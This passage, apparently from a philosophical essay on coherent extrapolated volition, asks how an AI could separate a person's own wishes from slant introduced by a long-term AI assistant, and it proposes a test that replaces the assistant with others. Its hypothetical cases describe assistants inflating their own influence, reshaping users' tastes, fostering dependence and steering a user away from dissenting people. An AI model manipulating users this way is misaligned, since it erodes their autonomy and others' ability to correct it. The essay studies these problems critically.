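But Yudkowsky allows the AI to extrapolate step by step. It can ask what Fred would count as wisdom if he knew more and thought faster, then put the question to that wiser Fred, and repeat this until the answer stops changing, keeping track of how far it has moved from the real Fred. Yudkowsky compares this to climbing a mountain from the foothills of the current self, since the finished volition can't be used to guide the steps that lead to it.

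A settled answer can still give the assistant too much influence. Suppose the question is how much weight the AI should give to the assistant's opinions, from 0 for none to 1 for complete control. In this invented example, Fred on his own would say 0.2, and the assistant recommends 0.9. If the current weight is *w*, the next answer combines their views in that proportion:

> next *w* = (1 − *w*) × 0.2 + *w* × 0.9 = 0.2 + 0.7*w*

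If the assistant starts with no weight, the answers run 0.20, 0.34, 0.44, 0.51 and so on, approaching two thirds. If it starts with complete control, they fall to the same value. So the starting point makes no difference here, but the assistant ends up with more than three times the weight Fred would give it.

This happens because the assistant influences how much influence it gets. The AI can prevent it by leaving the assistant out when it evaluates that question, much as a company director leaves the room while the board discusses the director's pay. The answer then stays at 0.2. This precaution seems compatible with the proposal, since Yudkowsky would let the AI try a second order of evaluation if the first produces nothing coherent, as long as it doesn't search through many orders. But the precaution won't help if Fred's figure of 0.2 also came from the assistant.

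Sometimes the answer may depend mainly on who asks. Arbital discusses a similar difficulty with someone who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. One could work out what this person would ask for after learning that their preferences are circular. If the result varies wildly with how one explains the circularity, Arbital suggests more modest help, such as letting them choose the toppings and making sure the pizza isn't poisonous. For Fred, modest help would mean making sure he gets box B and leaving the rest to him.

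Yudkowsky also worried about people who can answer questions about themselves only by asking a machine. He thought a CEV shouldn't argue with people or even show them its reasoning. He thought they should invent their own philosophies, or one day they would consult their extrapolated volitions and hear, "The only answering procedure you know is asking your volition." His worry is a reason to be cautious about showing people what an AI predicts they would want, even though seeing the prediction lets them object. If Fred takes every question about himself to his assistant, he is already close to depending on a machine this way. He has lost the ability to work out what he wants, which extrapolation needs because it is supposed to carry forward his own way of deciding.

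### An AI that affects its own forecast

The extrapolating AI will influence Fred too. Yudkowsky wants CEV to look ahead and check whether present choices threaten things people will later value. But its own output would be one of the main forces shaping that future, and he says he is still thinking about how to stop this from recursing infinitely. Arbital later lists recursion among the reasons CEV is too difficult a goal for the first AI anyone builds.

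Suppose that if Fred gets a diamond, he will learn about gemstones and come to treasure it, but if he doesn't, he will take up fishing and forget about it. If an AI gives him the diamond only when it predicts he will value it, either prediction will come true, so accuracy can't show which one the AI should have acted on. Looking further ahead doesn't help, because the AI's later decisions depend on forecasts of the same kind.

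Arbital breaks a similar loop in a safeguard that lets the contributors to a CEV project approve or reject the result. If any extrapolated people worry about this check, the AI is to delete the worry, so that the check can't change the result it checks. The AI could also extrapolate a Fred whose future contains no AI acting on the outcome. That resembles the no-influence standard that Carroll and colleagues tried on Bob. The standard is easier to apply to a system that hasn't started yet, since the forecast can begin just before someone switches the system on. But it would leave in place everything the assistant did in the previous twenty years.

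Yudkowsky also tried to remove the AI's reason to change people. In a mailing-list message of June 2004, *Re: Collective Volition: Wanting vs Doing*, he warned that an AI built to satisfy human utility functions (numerical scores for what people want) would alter humans to make them easy to satisfy. He wanted the AI instead to approximate the decisions that extrapolated humankind would make. Fred is unlikely to decide that someone should make him want whatever is in the nearest box. But if diamonds were easier to supply than what he used to want, an assistant may already have changed his tastes in this way. An extrapolation that starts from his present tastes will then lead to decisions that fit the changed tastes.

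Yudkowsky accepts that different initial definitions of volition might lead to different, equally self-consistent results, and he could live with that as long as the world turned out well. He says on LessWrong that when there are several such results, the AI should keep acceptable options open and not choose between them. That is a reason to let Fred have the diamond, because he can then keep it, sell it or give it to his sister.

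### Replacing the assistant

None of these rules separates the help Fred received from the slant that came with it. A further test might do so. It is a new suggestion and doesn't come from Yudkowsky or the philosophers of autonomy: *keep the wishes that survive replacing the assistant with an equally capable one of different leanings.* The AI would apply it like this:

1. Model Fred as he was just before the assistant began to influence him on the question.
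2. Rerun the years since then with another assistant that knows and remembers as much and is just as patient, but leans towards other things.
3. Repeat this with a range of assistants, and also rerun the same years several times with the original one.
4. Keep the wishes that usually appear whichever assistant he has.

The reruns with the original assistant are a control. Yudkowsky remarks that a bird chirping outside the programmers' window could have a huge effect on humanity's future, and small accidents must affect Fred's wishes too. Some of them would come out differently even if nothing about the assistant changed. The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

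| What Fred ends up believing or wanting | Ten runs with the original assistant | Ten runs with other assistants |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond is in box B | 10 | 10 |
| Diamonds are worth wanting | 9 | 2 |
| He should do something generous for his sister | 9 | 8 |
| He should give her a diamond | 8 | 1 |
| He should learn the accordion | 2 | 2 |

Every capable assistant finds the right box, so the AI can treat the fact as information. The taste for diamonds depends heavily on the original assistant's leaning, which gives the AI reason to suspect outside influence. The wish to learn the accordion is just as rare with the other assistants, but it is also rare with the original one, so it reflects chance rather than the assistant's slant.

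Fred's wish to repay his sister survives, so the AI has good reason to count it as part of him, even though he reached it in conversation with a machine. His choice of a diamond as the gift doesn't survive, and she might prefer a holiday. But if he has already promised her the diamond, the promise gives him a separate reason to buy it, which no rerun cancels.

Replacing the assistant is a fairer comparison than removing it. If Fred had spent twenty years without an assistant, he might be worse informed and might never have thought about what he owed his sister. Replacing the assistant keeps the amount of help the same and changes only its direction. Jakesch and colleagues made a similar comparison on a small scale with their two opinionated writing assistants. Notes in a person's own words also pass this test, because any assistant that stores Otto's words faithfully will give him back the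 same resolve.

Unlike a replay of how Fred formed an opinion, the test doesn't rely on his present judgement. It could therefore detect an influence that has also changed how he judges such influences, as happened to the version of Nora whose assistant altered her standards.

### Where the test fails

The test can't detect a leaning that all the assistants share. If their developers trained them on much the same books and websites, all of them may speak well of diamonds, and Fred's taste for diamonds will pass because no assistant in the reruns argued against it. The AI could include more unusual assistants, but somebody has to decide how unusual. If one of them always argues for selfishness, Fred's generosity towards his sister may fail the test too.

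A designer who chooses the range of assistants also influences which wishes survive. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) warns that an assistant which tries to infer people's "true" values without principled constraints may interpret their behaviour arbitrarily. It also warns that an assistant which serves only expressed wishes will reinforce impulses people would later reject, so removing all filtering isn't safe either.

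The designer also can't always separate an assistant's capability from its leanings. An assistant can be good at finding diamonds whatever its leanings, but being good at advising Fred about his family may include seeing that he owes his sister something. A replacement that never raises this may be a worse adviser, rather than an equally capable one with different leanings. The designer then needs a view about what Fred owes his sister before starting the test.

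The most serious problem is that many of the wishes people care about most would fail. If a different boy had sat next to Fred at school, Fred might have become a sailor and married someone else, but nobody would conclude that his love for his wife isn't really his.

The test is therefore better used to clear wishes than to condemn them. A wish that survives it has good support. If a wish fails, Fred can consider whether he still wants it now that he knows another assistant would have led him elsewhere. He might reasonably say yes, particularly if he has spent fifteen years learning to cut diamonds and has reasons that the assistant never gave him. But a life built on a distorted wish can make the wish look better founded than it was. Sharma and colleagues point out that people who act on inauthentic values may end up in circumstances that reflect the distortion. Fred's years among jewellers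 are weaker support for his taste if he is there only because of the assistant.

### When removing the aid removes the person

Fred could lose his assistant and still be recognisably Fred. Otto would lose much more, including his resolve about the paintings. Some healthy people may come to depend on an assistant almost as much. Sharma and colleagues illustrate severe attachment to an AI with a user who says, "I don't know who I am without you". They also found that signs of actual harm were more common when attachment and dependence were more severe, so such people may be at risk both from keeping the assistant and from losing it.

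Yudkowsky raises a related problem in the essay about infants, people with brain damage and people with Alzheimer's disease. If an AI extrapolated only their individual volitions, it might find that they lacked the moral and social complexity to want what most other people would call rescue. An infant might become a kind of super-infant rather than a human adult. He says the idea that infants should grow up comes from their genes and their parents, and isn't in the mind of a six-month-old.

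He uses this to argue for starting with humankind's collective volition, so that other people's wishes can count on behalf of those who can't yet form the relevant wishes. Humankind could later hand such decisions to individuals, whereas a system that began with separate individual volitions could never change to a collective one. He suggests that people might agree on a range of acceptable initial minds and require any mind outside that range to grow into it. But he doesn't think the moral answer is obvious, and he allows that a later civilisation might let the super-infants go their own way.

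This answer leaves out Otto's notebook. Other people's wishes can supply what his brain lacks, but so can the notebook, which contains what he himself decided. If he has written that the school should have his paintings, it would be odd to ignore the entry and ask the rest of humanity what should happen to them. The extended mind thesis is more useful here than it was for Fred, because it gives Otto a claim of his own where he would otherwise depend on other people's good intentions. An infant has no such record, so other people have to act on its behalf. Arbital includes very young children in the extrapolation partly because it would be unfair to ignore living people just for being powerless, and partly because they will live in the future that the AI helps to shape.

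Removing every outside influence would be even worse for an infant than for Fred, because it would destroy the process that gives a child wishes of its own. For some children, an assistant may now be part of that process.

### Someone with no earlier self

Suppose Mina has had the same assistant since infancy. It taught her to read, helped her through quarrels with friends and discussed every important choice with her. The replacement test can't work for her, because a model of her from before the assistant's influence would be a model of a newborn. Reruns from that point would produce many different women and wouldn't show which wishes are Mina's.

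*The Problem of Self-Creation* (Callard, 2018) describes a general form of this difficulty, adapted from the philosopher Galen Strawson. If someone's new values follow from the ones she already has, she is only working out who she already was, and if they don't, the change isn't her own doing. Mina's new values would either follow from values the assistant gave her or come from something other than her.

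Some critics of CEV would say that looking for an original Mina was always a mistake. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) rejects the idea of a hidden goal that an AI must help humanity discover, and denies that people build their culture's ethics on top of a shared human core. If that is right, the AI won't find Mina's real values by taking away what she learned. She would also be less unusual than she first appears, since people who grew up with parents and teachers would have no untouched self to return to either.

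Giving weight to Mina's past values doesn't solve the problem. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) cites Pettigrew's view that someone whose values change should be guided by a weighted combination of their past, present and future values. For Fred, that would give some weight to the values he had as a young man, when he didn't care about jewellery, but all of Mina's past values formed with the assistant's help. The paper also points out that people are more likely to trust a well-aligned model, which makes it more likely to shape their values. Because Mina's assistant was good to her, she may have had little reason to question it.

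Callard answers the dilemma by saying that a person's earlier efforts can depend on the values she is trying to acquire. This is plausible for someone learning to love music, who already tries to hear what she can't yet appreciate. An AI can't easily use this answer to choose a starting point for extrapolating Mina, because it would first have to know which values she is growing towards. That looks like the reaching down from above that Yudkowsky forbids. The AI could still count her efforts as evidence if she has begun to question the assistant or to look for people who disagree with it.

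His insistence on the current self is more helpful. The AI can start with Mina as she is now, including the values she learned from the assistant, and count notes in her own words as hers. It doesn't need to work out who she was before she had the assistant. *Autonomy and the Paradox of Self-Creation* (2009) discusses the political metaphor behind the word "autonomy", in which an autonomous person, like a self-governing state, isn't ruled by external forces. One could add that a country may govern itself under a constitution that foreigners drafted, as long as its citizens understand it and can amend it.

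So the AI could apply the replacement test forwards. It would take Mina as she is today and extrapolate several years in which she talks with other people and with equally capable assistants that disagree with hers. It would keep the wishes she still holds after hearing them out. This doesn't require a version of her from before she had the assistant, and she keeps the help she is used to. It also gives her the experience of disagreement that other people usually get growing up among friends, relatives and teachers who want different things.

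The forward test would fail if the assistant had taught her not to listen to anyone else. Her wishes would then survive every replacement, but only because she never considered the alternatives. The AI might recognise this if her history showed that the assistant had steered her away from people who disagreed. It still couldn't tell what she would have wanted if she had been able to listen. Until she can listen, the safest thing the AI could do is keep her choices open and make sure other people can reach her.
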